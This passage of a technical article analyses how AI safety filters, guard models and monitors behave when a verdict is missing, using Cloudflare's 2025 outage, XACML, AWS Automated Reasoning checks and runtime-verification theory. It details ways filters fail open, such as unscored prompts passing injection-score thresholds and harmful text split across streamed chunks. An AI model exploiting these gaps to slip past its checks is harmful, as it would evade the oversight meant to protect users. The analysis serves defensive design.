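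Exclusion looks like the neutral choice, but it assumes that the missing outputs are as harmful on average as the rest. If m is the share of outputs without a verdict, h₁ the harm rate among outputs with a verdict and h₀ the harm rate among those without, then

true rate = (1 − m) × h₁ + m × h₀

Exclusion reports h₁, so its error is

h₁ − true rate = m × (h₁ − h₀)

In the run, m is 0.04, h₁ is 0.0625 and h₀ is 10 out of 40, or 0.25. The error is 0.04 × (0.0625 − 0.25) = −0.0075, which matches the 0.75-percentage-point shortfall in the 6.25 percent figure. The error disappears only if no verdicts are missing or if h₀ equals h₁. A network fault that hits requests at random would make the two equal on average, but a judge that refuses to discuss harmful material would not.

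BELLS-O has evidence of such refusals. On the jailbreak and prompt injection sets, gpt-oss-20b wrote 4,827 refusals, and only 86 of them (under 2 percent) were for benign prompts, although at least 6 percent of the prompts were benign. The bias can also be toward benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were cut off on 1,891 prompts in the same sets, more than half of them benign. The direction of the error depends on why the verdict is missing, so a single total for "parse failures" isn't enough to correct it.

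The choice of rule has changed published results by several points. When Waibl and colleagues excluded gpt-oss-20b's refusals instead of counting them as misses, its detection rate on harmful responses rose by 7.0 points. On jailbreaks, the larger gpt-oss-120b detects 18.5 points more than gpt-oss-20b if refusals are excluded, but only 11.1 points more if they count as blocks. When Anthropic's classifiers stopped a Claude model from replying, the researchers counted the stop as a verdict of harmful. This gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a false positive rate of 14.4 percent on jailbreak tests, compared with 3.5 percent if the stops are excluded.

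Oblakov and colleagues also exclude missing verdicts, and point out that this can raise a model's score but never lower it, compared with counting each missing verdict as an error. In the worst case among their 1,540 combinations of model and dataset, a model had no usable verdict on 421 of 1,709 texts. Its score on the remaining texts carried the same weight as a score based on a full set of verdicts.

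Some researchers publish a range instead. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often a judge changes its verdict when the policy is rewritten. Gemini-Flash returned malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons. The paper gives its rate of changed verdicts as 7.6 percent if those comparisons are excluded and 26.6 percent if they all count as changes, and says the true rate lies between the two. The upper figure is the worst case for those comparisons, but the true rate could be below 7.6 percent, because it would be about 6.0 percent if none of the 153 was a change. The range also leaves out 55 of the study's 300 items because an earlier part of the test had produced unparseable replies for them.

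Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied a benchmark that runs 400 attacks on an AI agent and records each as a success or a failure. When the model's server rejected every request, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0 percent, as if the agent had resisted every attack. A useless defence could therefore look perfect if it caused the server to reject requests. The researchers add a third verdict, inconclusive, and calculate the success rate only on conclusive cases. They also report separately how many cases changed between conclusive and inconclusive.

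If a safety team can read its own outputs, reviewing a sample of those with missing verdicts is better than choosing a rule. In the invented run, the harm rate must lie between 6.0 and 10.0 percent, whatever the 40 missing verdicts would have been. If a reviewer read a random 20 of the 40 and found 5 harmful, the best estimate would be 10 harmful outputs among the 40 and a total rate of 7.0 percent. Allowing for the small sample, the plausible range would narrow to about 6.4 to 7.9 percent.

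## Cloudflare's bot classifier, November 2025: one missing score, three outcomes

On 18 November 2025, a machine-learning classifier at Cloudflare stopped scoring traffic for a large part of the web at once, whereas an unreadable reply from a guard model usually affects only one verdict. Cloudflare's network sits between visitors and websites, and the company estimates that about 20 percent of websites use it. Its Bot Management product scores each request from 1 (almost certainly sent by a program) to 99 (almost certainly sent by a person), and website owners write rules that block low scores. Although the classifier judges visitors rather than text, those rules still produce some outcome when a score is missing.

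### How a permission change stopped the classifier

Cloudflare (2025) published a post-mortem the same day. The classifier bases its predictions on features, which are individual traits of a request, and reads the list of features from a file. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes to keep up with new bots, and Cloudflare sends the result to every machine on its network. The query was of this type:

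```sql
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features' ORDER BY name;
```

The query selects a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. This had been harmless because accounts could see the details of tables in only one database, `default`. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a permission change that also let accounts see a second database, `r0`, which holds the underlying tables. The query then returned columns from both databases without an error and filled the file with duplicates.

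The scoring module normally used about 60 features and reserved memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200, so the module failed. (Cloudflare also says the file doubled, which would give only about 120 features, and doesn't explain the difference.) The first errors reached customers at 11:28.

Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so at first each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the cluster ran the query. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), from Cisco's network-monitoring business ThousandEyes, describes how a test of one service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which it hosts elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. They replaced it with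 an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

### Errors, zeros and weaker spam detection

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. A proxy is the software that handles each request on its way to the website. Both received the bad file. FL2 called `unwrap()`, a function in the Rust programming language that crashes if it gets an error instead of a result, so visitors got an HTTP 5xx error page. X, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the services affected.

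FL kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked low scores turned away real visitors, while websites that didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected.

It was probably an accident of the code that one proxy stopped traffic and the other didn't. In a second outage, on 5 December, FL failed instead of FL2. Cloudflare had switched off an internal testing tool, and FL then tried to read a result that didn't exist. For about 25 minutes, it returned errors to customers who accounted for 28 percent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

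The third outcome in November was in Cloudflare's Email Security product, which temporarily lost a source of IP reputation data, a different input from the bot score. Mail kept arriving, but spam detection became less accurate and some checks on newly registered domains didn't trigger. The product also failed to move some messages automatically, and staff later reviewed and fixed all the affected messages. Cloudflare observed no critical impact on customers, but gives no figure for the spam that got through.

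| Component | Missing input | Effect | What people saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FL2 | bot score | stopped the request | an error page |
| FL | bot score, replaced by zero | depended on the customer's rules | a normal-looking block, or nothing |
| Email Security | IP reputation | delivered mail with weaker checks | possibly more spam |

Site owners on FL probably had the hardest problem to diagnose, because blocked human visitors looked like blocked bots. Cloudflare's dashboard puts scores of zero in a separate group, which should have revealed the fault. But most Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to the dashboard, because Turnstile, the test its login page used to tell people from bots, had failed to load.

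### A missing score stored as a number

The zero that FL assigned is a sentinel value, an ordinary-looking number that stands for "no score". Cloudflare's *Bot scores* defines it as "Not computed" and states that it doesn't mean the request is safe or human. It lists only routine causes, such as internal requests and requests that another feature handled first. Cloudflare's *Bot Management skips* adds a few more, including requests to purge stored copies of pages. A customer who read both pages would expect occasional zeros, but wouldn't expect every request in a morning to have one.

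In a rule, zero behaves like any other number. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggests two ways to handle scores from 1 to 29. In simplified form:

```
A: block if score lt 30 and not verified_bot

B: block if score eq 1
   challenge if score gt 1 and score lt 30
```

The page describes A as applying to scores of 1 and of 2 through 29, but A also blocks visitors who have no score, because their score is recorded as zero, which is less than 30. B lets them all through. On 18 November, a site on FL that used A would have blocked its customers, while a site that used B would have admitted every bot. The post-mortem mentions only the false positives.

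Some of Cloudflare's other products put the sentinel at the opposite end of the scale. One scores prompts for signs of prompt injection, which is text written to subvert an AI model's instructions. Low scores again mean danger, but 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request, according to its *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* suggests blocking scores below 20, 30 or 50, depending on the customer's tolerance for risk, so an unscored prompt passes all three thresholds. The page also advises customers to start by logging scores below 40 and reviewing the results, but that log would also omit unscored prompts.

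Cloudflare's web application firewall, which looks for attacks on websites, uses both 100 and 0 for requests it hasn't scored. Cloudflare's *WAF attack score* explains that 100 means the scoring system received the request but skipped scoring it. In exported logs, 0 means the request never reached the scoring system, for instance because an earlier rule stopped it. An analyst who counted every score of 20 or less in those logs as an attack would include all the zeros. The dashboard labels a score of 100 "Unscored", but customers can't use that label in a rule.

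The invented run of 1,000 outputs shows how much the choice of number matters. Suppose the classifier uses the same kind of scale, with all 60 unsafe outputs below 20 and all 900 safe ones between 20 and 99. The other 40 have no score. The table gives the number of outputs released:

| Stored for the 40 missing scores | Block rule: stop if score < 20 | Allow rule: release if score ≥ 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
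| 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 100 | 940 | 940 |
| NULL, in a SQL WHERE clause | 940 | 900 |

If a sentinel number stands in for a missing score, the allow rule and the block rule release the same outputs, because any number falls on one side of the threshold or the other. Whoever picked the number has decided whether the filter fails open or closed, perhaps years before anyone wrote the filter. If the missing score is NULL, both comparisons are Unknown, so the engineer's choice of rule determines whether the output is released.

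Cloudflare's rules language has something like NULL. According to Cloudflare's *Values*, if a rule refers to a list item or key that doesn't exist, the result is a "missing value", and any comparison with it is false. This is closer to the two-valued SQL that Libkin and Peterfreund proposed than to ordinary SQL, because `not` turns that false into true. The bot score is a plain number, so a missing score doesn't become a "missing value".

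A true-or-false field can also hide a missing verdict. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists one that records whether a prompt contains an unsafe topic. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.detected*, the related fields take default values if Cloudflare finds no prompt in the request. The default for this field is presumably false, so a harmful prompt that Cloudflare failed to recognise as a prompt would look the same as a harmless one. On a page that should always receive prompts, a rule can catch this by also checking whether Cloudflare detected one.

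For numerical scores, the simplest fix is to test for the sentinel before applying any threshold:

```
if score eq 0:       handle as unknown
elif score lt 30:    block
else:                allow
```

Some zero scores are routine, so an operator should set an alert for a sudden rise in their share rather than for every zero. Challenging unscored visitors would be a reasonable compromise, since people could pass and most bots couldn't, but it might not have worked on 18 November because Turnstile was also down.

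### Falling back on the last good configuration

After the December outage, Cloudflare promised that a bad configuration file would no longer cause it to drop requests. If a file was corrupt or exceeded a limit, the system would log the error and then either return to a known-good state or "pass traffic without scoring". Some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

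Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, identified two places where better handling could have contained the November failure. The code that read the file should have had validated defaults to fall back on, and the proxy could have let traffic through "with a passable classification" when the bot module failed.

That second idea could be worse than passing traffic without a score. The plan doesn't specify a value, but if the proxy gave every unscored request a 50, for example, those requests would pass rules that block low scores, and nobody could distinguish them from requests the classifier had scored 50. A documented sentinel at least lets customers test for a missing score.

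In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that the work was complete. Its systems now use the last known good configuration where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, Cloudflare has decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot classifier is its worked example:

```
if the new file is readable:      use it
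elif the old file is available:   keep using the old file
else:                             fail open
```

Using the old file produces real verdicts, unlike failing open or closed. On 18 November, a file from 11:00 would probably have scored the afternoon's traffic almost as well as a fresh one. Cloudflare estimates that sensible defaults would at worst have lost some real-time fine-tuning.

A configuration becomes riskier to use as it ages. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, a Cloudflare announcement from August 2026, describes a newer version of the classifier that retrains continuously and can recognise an attack technique in the week it appears. An old copy would miss techniques that had appeared since, so operators need to limit how long they use it.

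This remedy works only when a bad update broke the classifier. An old configuration can't supply a verdict if the classifier timed out, ran over its quota or gave an unparseable reply. The system also has to detect that the new file is bad. If the duplicates had brought the total to 150 features instead of more than 200, the file would have been under the limit, and the module might have loaded it and produced wrong scores that looked normal.

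Cloudflare now also sends most configuration changes to its network in stages and reverses them automatically if monitoring finds a problem. In November, an automated test detected the fault three minutes after the first customer errors. A classifier that fails open doesn't cause customer errors, so the monitoring has to count unscored requests. Otherwise a rollout that disables the classifier could pass every stage undetected.

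### Why bots are an easier case than harmful content

Pope's main reason to fail open for bots is that customers can tolerate an occasional bot but are harmed more by turning away a real visitor. Bots also tend to do damage in bulk, so one copied page or guessed password rarely matters much, and the website's other defences still apply.

Failing closed in November also led some customers to give up Cloudflare's protection. ThousandEyes saw websites start to redirect their traffic around Cloudflare at about 11:48, and X didn't return until the next day. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several high-profile sites seemed to have bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. One company he was working with had a huge increase in log volume and was still trying to work out how much of it was malicious. These sites had lost the firewall as well as the bot score, so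 they would have been safer if Cloudflare had passed their traffic without a score and kept the other checks running.

Using the last good configuration should often suit harmful-content filters as well, because the previous version of a classifier will still recognise most requests for help making a bomb. It doesn't suit an update meant to stop a newly discovered jailbreak, because going back to the old version makes the jailbreak work again.

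Failing open is harder to justify for harmful content. It would be justified only if a single missed output did little or reversible damage and attackers were unlikely to notice the gap. Email Security's staff could go back and fix the affected messages, but nobody can make a user forget instructions for a weapon. Turner pointed out that attackers could see from public internet records when a website had left Cloudflare, and a chatbot user could find a gap just by retrying a forbidden prompt. A filter for rude language in a company's internal chatbot might meet both conditions, but one for biological weapons would not.

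Cloudflare uses a stricter rule for harmful content. Its AI Gateway, which passes requests from applications to AI models, can check them with Llama Guard. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the gateway blocks a request if the guard model doesn't respond and the customer has set at least one hazard category to "block". A preview version of Cloudflare's documentation adds that the request proceeds unchecked if categories are set only to "flag". The customer's view of how serious a category is therefore also determines what happens in an outage. But because one "block" setting is enough, a company that blocks only sexual content and flags everything else would lose all its checked traffic while the guard model was down.

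## Checkers that report "unknown" as a named result

Cloudflare's bot score uses an ordinary number, zero, to mean that there is no score. Some other checkers return a named result when they can't decide. XACML, a standard for access control, has `Indeterminate`. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks have five such results. In runtime verification, the study of checking a system while it runs, a monitor can return "inconclusive". A program is less likely to treat a named result as a clean one, but none of these checkers releases or withholds anything itself, and the code that does so can still fail open.

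### XACML: one Indeterminate, two opposite actions

XACML is a language for writing rules about who may do what, such as which doctors may open a patient's record. The standard, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), separates the policy decision point, which evaluates the policies and returns a decision, from the policy enforcement point, which requests that decision and then allows or refuses the action. In a safety filter built this way, the filter would be the enforcement point, and the classifier's verdict would be one of the facts the policies test.

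| Decision | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Permit | the policies allow the action |
| Deny | the policies forbid it |
| NotApplicable | no policy matched the request |
| Indeterminate | the decision point could not decide, for instance because a fact was missing or a policy had a syntax error |

OASIS's draft of version 4.0 keeps the same four.

Several policies may apply to one request, and a combining algorithm merges their results. If a policy fails, the decision point records what it could have returned. `Indeterminate{D}` means the policy could have returned Deny but not Permit, `Indeterminate{P}` means the reverse, and `Indeterminate{DP}` means it could have returned either.

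Suppose a filter works under two policies. Policy A permits release to any active account. Policy B denies release if a classifier has found the text unsafe. The classifier times out, so Policy B fails. The combining algorithm is deny-overrides, in which a single Deny beats any number of Permits:

```
Policy A                          Permit
Policy B                          Indeterminate{D}
deny-overrides on A and B         Indeterminate{DP}
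reply to the enforcement point    Indeterminate
```

Policy B's failure matters here because a Deny from Policy B would have overridden Policy A's Permit. If Policy B could only have returned Permit, the combined result would have been Permit, because no result from Policy B could have changed it. SQL evaluates `TRUE OR Unknown` as True for the same reason.

The enforcement point determines what happens next. A deny-biased one applies an allow rule, permitting the action only if the decision is Permit, so it withholds the text on Indeterminate. A permit-biased one applies a block rule, refusing only if the decision is Deny, so it releases the same text. The standard also defines a "base" enforcement point but leaves its behaviour on Indeterminate and NotApplicable undefined. Under OASIS's security notes in the same document, an enforcement point must refuse without an explicit Permit. This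 contradicts the permit-biased option, but the notes are only advisory, so the standard still allows it.

The bias helps only if the Indeterminate result reaches the enforcement point. If we apply the two policies to the invented run of 1,000 outputs and assume every account is active, Policy B is NotApplicable for the 900 safe outputs, returns Deny for the 60 unsafe ones and fails on the other 40.

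| Combining algorithm | Decision on the 40 | Deny-biased filter releases | Permit-biased filter releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deny-overrides | Indeterminate | 900 | 940 |
| deny-overrides, legacy version for policies | Deny | 900 | 900 |
| permit-unless-deny | Permit | 940 | 940 |
| deny-unless-permit | Permit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The legacy algorithm turns any failed policy into a Deny, so it fails closed but makes the 40 look like unsafe verdicts. Permit-unless-deny turns the failure into a Permit, so even a deny-biased filter releases the 40. OASIS calls permit-unless-deny and deny-unless-permit particularly useful at the top level because they always give a definite answer.

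Deny-unless-permit releases even the 60 unsafe outputs, despite its cautious-sounding name, because Policy A's Permit is enough to satisfy it. It works as an allow rule only if the Permit depends on a safe verdict. With a single policy that permits release when the classifier has found the text safe, it would release 900 outputs.

The counts for deny-overrides also depend on a setting called `MustBePresent`, which controls what happens when a policy looks up a missing fact. The counts apply when it is True and the lookup gives Indeterminate. If it is False, described in the standard as the default value, the lookup returns an empty list. Policy B then finds no "unsafe" in the list and returns NotApplicable, just as it does for a safe output. The combined decision is Permit, and both kinds of filter release 940. SQL's NOT EXISTS query fails open in the same way.

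OASIS warns about this kind of rule, giving the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. The server that holds the credit information may be down, or the person may be able to hide it. If the decision point can't determine whether someone is a credit risk, it may let them in. OASIS recommends avoiding negative rules where possible, but keeps them in the language because they can be very efficient.

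An operator may not hear about the 40 either. An XACML policy can attach an obligation to a Permit or a Deny, which is an extra action the enforcement point must take, such as writing a log entry. An Indeterminate never carries obligations, so a filter that logs only through them has no record of the missing verdicts. However, the decision point can send the status code `missing-attribute` with the names of the facts it needs, and the enforcement point may then look them up and ask again. A filter could use this to rerun the classifier before it falls back on either bias.

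### Amazon's seven results, none of which blocks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a model's answer with a company's written rules, such as an HR handbook. They look for claims that the rules contradict. Other filters handle harmful content. In its general release announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules.

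The guarantee covers only the second of two steps. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that several language models first translate the question and answer into formal logic. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent, then compares the translation with the rules. Suppose a rule gives parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service, and the chatbot tells a full-time employee of 18 months that they qualify. If the models translate this correctly, the solver can prove the answer right. But the models can make translation mistakes, which the solver can't detect.

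The service returns a finding for each factual claim, and each finding has exactly one of seven types:

| Result | Meaning | AWS's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `VALID` | the rules prove the claim | serve the answer, but check for parts that the models could not translate |
| `INVALID` | the claim contradicts the rules | rewrite or block the answer |
| `SATISFIABLE` | the claim may be true or false, depending on facts not given | add the missing conditions, ask the user, or serve the answer with a caveat |
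| `IMPOSSIBLE` | the input or the rules contradict themselves | find the contradiction |
| `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS` | the models disagreed about what the text means | ask the user to clarify, or describe the policy's variables better |
| `TOO_COMPLEX` | the input was too long or complicated to process | shorten the input or simplify the rules |
| `NO_TRANSLATIONS` | some or all of the text matched nothing in the rules | see which parts the other findings leave out |

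`VALID` corresponds to a safe verdict and `INVALID` to an unsafe one. The other five are unknown verdicts, and distinguishing them is useful because they need different responses. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives "Can they take leave?" as an example of an ambiguous question, because it doesn't say who "they" are. A follow-up question could resolve the ambiguity, but it wouldn't help with an answer that was too complex to check.

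According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the checks work only in "detect mode", so they return findings and leave the application to serve, rewrite or query the answer. An application that ignores the findings serves even `INVALID` answers. One that blocks only `INVALID` answers has a block rule and serves all five kinds of unknown.

AWS defines the overall result as the worst of the findings, which it ranks from worst to best as `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS`, `IMPOSSIBLE`, `INVALID`, `SATISFIABLE` and `VALID`. If one claim in an answer contradicts the rules and another is ambiguous, the overall result is `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS`. A program that blocks only when the overall result is `INVALID` will then serve an answer that the solver has shown to be wrong. The ranking also leaves out `TOO_COMPLEX` and `NO_TRANSLATIONS`, so a developer who uses it has to decide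 where those belong.

An allow rule that looks at every finding avoids both problems. Here each finding is a dictionary whose only key is its type:

```python
if findings and all("valid" in f for f in findings):
    serve(answer)
```

This rule may be too strict for some applications. AWS includes a `NO_TRANSLATIONS` finding whenever the models fail to translate part of the relevant text, so a single untranslated remark could block a correct answer. But ignoring that finding is also risky. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late on the strength of a forged doctor's note, and the claim might come back `VALID` if the policy has no variable for fake notes.

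A developer can also change how often the checks report ambiguity by setting the share of models that must agree on a translation. Lowering this threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 means fewer inputs come back as `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS`, but more of the definite results rest on a wrong translation. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* confirms that translation errors can produce an incorrect `VALID`. A low rate of unknown verdicts is therefore not evidence that the check is accurate, because the developer may have lowered the threshold.

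### "Never emits X" cannot be confirmed while output continues

In XACML and Amazon's checks, an unknown verdict usually means something went wrong or a fact was missing. A monitor that reads a growing sequence can lack a verdict even when it works correctly and has read the whole sequence so far, because the verdict may depend on parts that don't exist yet.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave such monitors three answers. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a notation for rules about sequences, such as "always p" or "no p until q". If u is the sequence so far and φ is the rule, the monitor's answer is

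- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- inconclusive, otherwise.

This resembles the test for a certain answer in a database, except that the unknowns are future events instead of NULLs. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that once the monitor has answered true or false, no later event can change that answer.

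A monitor checking the rule that a chatbot never emits a certain password can return false or inconclusive, but never true. If the chatbot has written 500 words without the password, the next word could still be the password, which would break the rule. The chatbot could also continue forever without writing it, which would satisfy the rule. Because both continuations are possible, the result is inconclusive, and the same is true after any number of words. If the password does appear, the result becomes false and stays false.

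Other rules behave differently:

| Rule | Can some finite text prove it broken? | Can some finite text prove it kept? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| never emits the password | yes | no |
| eventually gives a helpline number | no | yes |
| no password before the end marker | yes | yes |
| every request eventually gets an answer | no | no |

A strict allow rule releases text only when the monitor has answered true. On an open-ended stream with the requirement "never emits the password", it would release nothing, however good the classifier was. A block rule would release text until the password appeared. Retrying can't help, because the inconclusive verdict isn't caused by a failure. Bauer and colleagues point out that someone who knew the monitor would stay inconclusive forever could conclude that a requirement of this kind held, but nobody can wait that long.

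The simplest way to make confirmation possible is to give the output an end. The third rule in the table has the same form as an example in the 2007 paper, in which a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. If initialisation finishes before any thread starts, the monitor returns true, whatever happens later. Similarly, a filter can hold a chatbot's answer until the end marker arrives, judge it whole and release it. The allow rule could release 900 outputs in the invented run because all 1,000 were finished. If it had required confirmation while they were still growing, it would have released none. The drawback is that users see nothing until the answer is complete.

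A filter can also check text in bounded chunks. "The next 200 characters do not contain the password" is true or false as soon as those characters exist, so the filter can hold each chunk until it has checked it. Azure's asynchronous mode lacks this protection because it sends the text before the verdict.

A password may be split across two chunks. To avoid releasing any part of an m-character password, the filter has to hold back the last m − 1 characters it has seen until more text arrives, which is 11 characters for a 12-character password. Harmful content has no fixed length. Instructions for a weapon could run across many chunks that each look harmless, so an answer can be unsafe even if every chunk passes. Checking each new chunk together with everything before it reduces the problem, but by the time the combination looks dangerous, the user already has the earlier chunks.

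A monitor can also resolve an unknown verdict by using knowledge of the system it watches. Bauer and colleagues assume that anything may come next. Bollig describes a system that emits any number of routine events, then either one error or one "r" event, and then only routine events forever. Until the error or the "r" arrives, the monitor can't determine whether an error will occur. After the "r", it can return true for "no error occurs", because the system can no longer produce one. A filter could use the same method if the rest of an output came from a fixed template, but a language model that is still generating text freely can usually produce almost anything.

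Some monitors divide "inconclusive" further, much as XACML divides Indeterminate. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split it into "possibly true" and "possibly false". A chatbot that must never emit the password gets "possibly true" as long as it hasn't emitted it. If the rule is that every request needs an answer, the verdict is "possibly false" while a request is unanswered. The labels give an operator more information, but a filter that releases text on "possibly true" is still a block rule for the password, because it releases everything until the violation.

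### Checking the next action instead of the whole future

Software agents that send emails and move money have a harder version of this problem, because they can't take a payment back. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) develops a theory of gates that check each action before the agent carries it out. One example is a policy that caps the total an assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day. A gate can enforce the cap by adding every proposed transfer to that recipient's total for the day and refusing the transfer if the sum is too high, even though no gate could confirm in advance that the assistant will never exceed the cap.

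An allow rule can therefore work on an endless stream if the filter only has to confirm that adding the next piece won't break the rule, not that the whole stream will be safe.

Ray proves that gates like this can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite step that the gate can recognise. The policy "never emits the password" meets this condition, but "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block a payment that the agent was about to confirm.

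The proof assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. In practice a classifier has to answer that question, and Ray analyses its mistakes separately. His definition of a gate takes a score between 0 and 1 for each such question and has no value for a missing score. His model still implies that blocking is a safe response to a missing score, since an action that doesn't happen can't break a policy of this type.

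That result leaves out the side effects of blocking, such as delays and retries. An agent that can't send an email may try another tool, so the gate can change what it does next. Ray shows that scores on a fixed set of recorded actions may then fail to predict how the agent and the gate will perform together. To find out what blocking on missing scores would do, an operator has to test it with the agent running.

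## Choosing what happens when there is no verdict

Ray's model includes no penalty for blocking a harmless action. An operator deciding whether to release or withhold unknown outputs needs to know how bad it is to block a harmless one and how bad it is to release a harmful one, and needs an estimate of how many are harmful.

### The release threshold

Let h be the share of unknown outputs that are harmful, L the loss from releasing a harmful output and C the cost of withholding a harmless one. Assume that the other two results, releasing a harmless output and withholding a harmful one, cost nothing. The average cost per unknown output is then h × L for releasing and (1 − h) × C for withholding. Releasing is cheaper when

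```
h × L          <  (1 − h) × C
h × L + h × C  <  C
h              <  C / (C + L)
```

If L is 100 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.99 percent. In the invented run of 1,000 outputs, 10 of the 40 unknown outputs are harmful, so h is 0.25. The expected loss per output is 25 for releasing and 0.75 for withholding, or 1,000 and 30 for all 40. If h were 0.005, the expected loss per output would be 0.5 for releasing and 0.995 for withholding, so the operator should release.

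Only the ratio of L to C matters, so the operator doesn't need to put either in money. They can estimate the ratio by asking how many harmless answers they would withhold to stop one harmful answer. With h at 0.25, releasing is the better choice only if L is less than three times C. Park and colleagues made an informal version of this comparison when they designed PolicyGuard to block on every error.

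### Human review and Chow's rule

A third option is to have a person read the output. Assume that the reviewer always decides correctly and that each review costs r, including the cost of the delay. Review is the cheapest option when r is below both h × L and (1 − h) × C, which means

r/L < h < 1 − r/C

With r at 0.6, review is cheapest when h is between 0.6 and 40 percent:

| h | Release | Withhold | Review | Cheapest |
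| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.6 | review |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.6 | release |

If r rises above C × L / (C + L), which is about 0.99 here, review never has the lowest expected loss, and the operator goes back to using the first threshold.

Researchers in pattern recognition have studied the same problem for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule specifies when declining is cheaper than risking a mistake. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, the classifier should

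- answer "harmful" if p > 1 − c
- decline if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c
- answer "harmless" if p < c.

The review formula gives the same band, apart from its end points, when L and C are 1 and r equals c. Including L and C extends the rule to mistakes that are not equally bad.

Chow's rule uses a separate probability for each text, but an operator with 40 missing verdicts has at best an average probability for the group. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) says a classifier has good reason to decline to give a verdict when the text is ambiguous or when it is unlike anything in the training data. A timeout is neither of these, and it is evidence about the text only if some kinds of text time out more often than others.

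The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. A guess at h can also be wrong. Withholding when releasing would have been better adds at most C to the expected loss per output, while releasing when withholding would have been better can add up to L. If an operator releases because they believe h is 0.005 and it is really 0.02, the expected loss per output is 2 instead of 0.98. Withholding is therefore safer when L is much larger than C and nobody has measured h.

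### Are unknown outputs more harmful than the rest?

If verdicts went missing at random, h would equal the overall harm rate, which is 7 percent in the invented run. But h could be higher if long, unusual or foreign-language text is both harder to score and more often harmful. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it covers only one half of the claim.

Long text is harder to score. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of guard models on labelled samples surrounded by neutral Wikipedia text. At about 32,000 words, four configurations produced unparseable replies on 6.5 to 39.7 percent of texts, while the other 11 stayed below 0.3 percent. A bigger problem was that the models called harmful text safe. The share of harmful samples they detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, and a count of unknown verdicts would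 miss most of that loss. Because the test used a fixed mix of harmful and harmless samples, it can't show whether long texts are more often harmful in real traffic.

Refusals are the best reason to expect a high h. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-20b refused harmful prompts more often than benign ones. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar tendency in a harmless task, rewriting hate speech to remove the toxicity. With a few exceptions, the texts that models refused to rewrite were more toxic than the dataset's average.

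But a refusal may also be a reaction to a sensitive subject. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked models which of two passages from a collection of medical texts about COVID-19 better answered a query. One model declined a quarter of the items and another declined none. Very few of those passages can have been dangerous, so an operator who withheld them would have withheld almost entirely harmless text. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian Portuguese model, Claude was the judge and refused to score any answer to two of six safety questions. Those refusals depended on the question, so they are not evidence of whether an answer was harmful.

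Some evidence suggests that foreign-language text carries greater risk. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful prompts in English, but 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Stronger models may not have this gap. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and across all four languages tested, and the average score of the other 12 models fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

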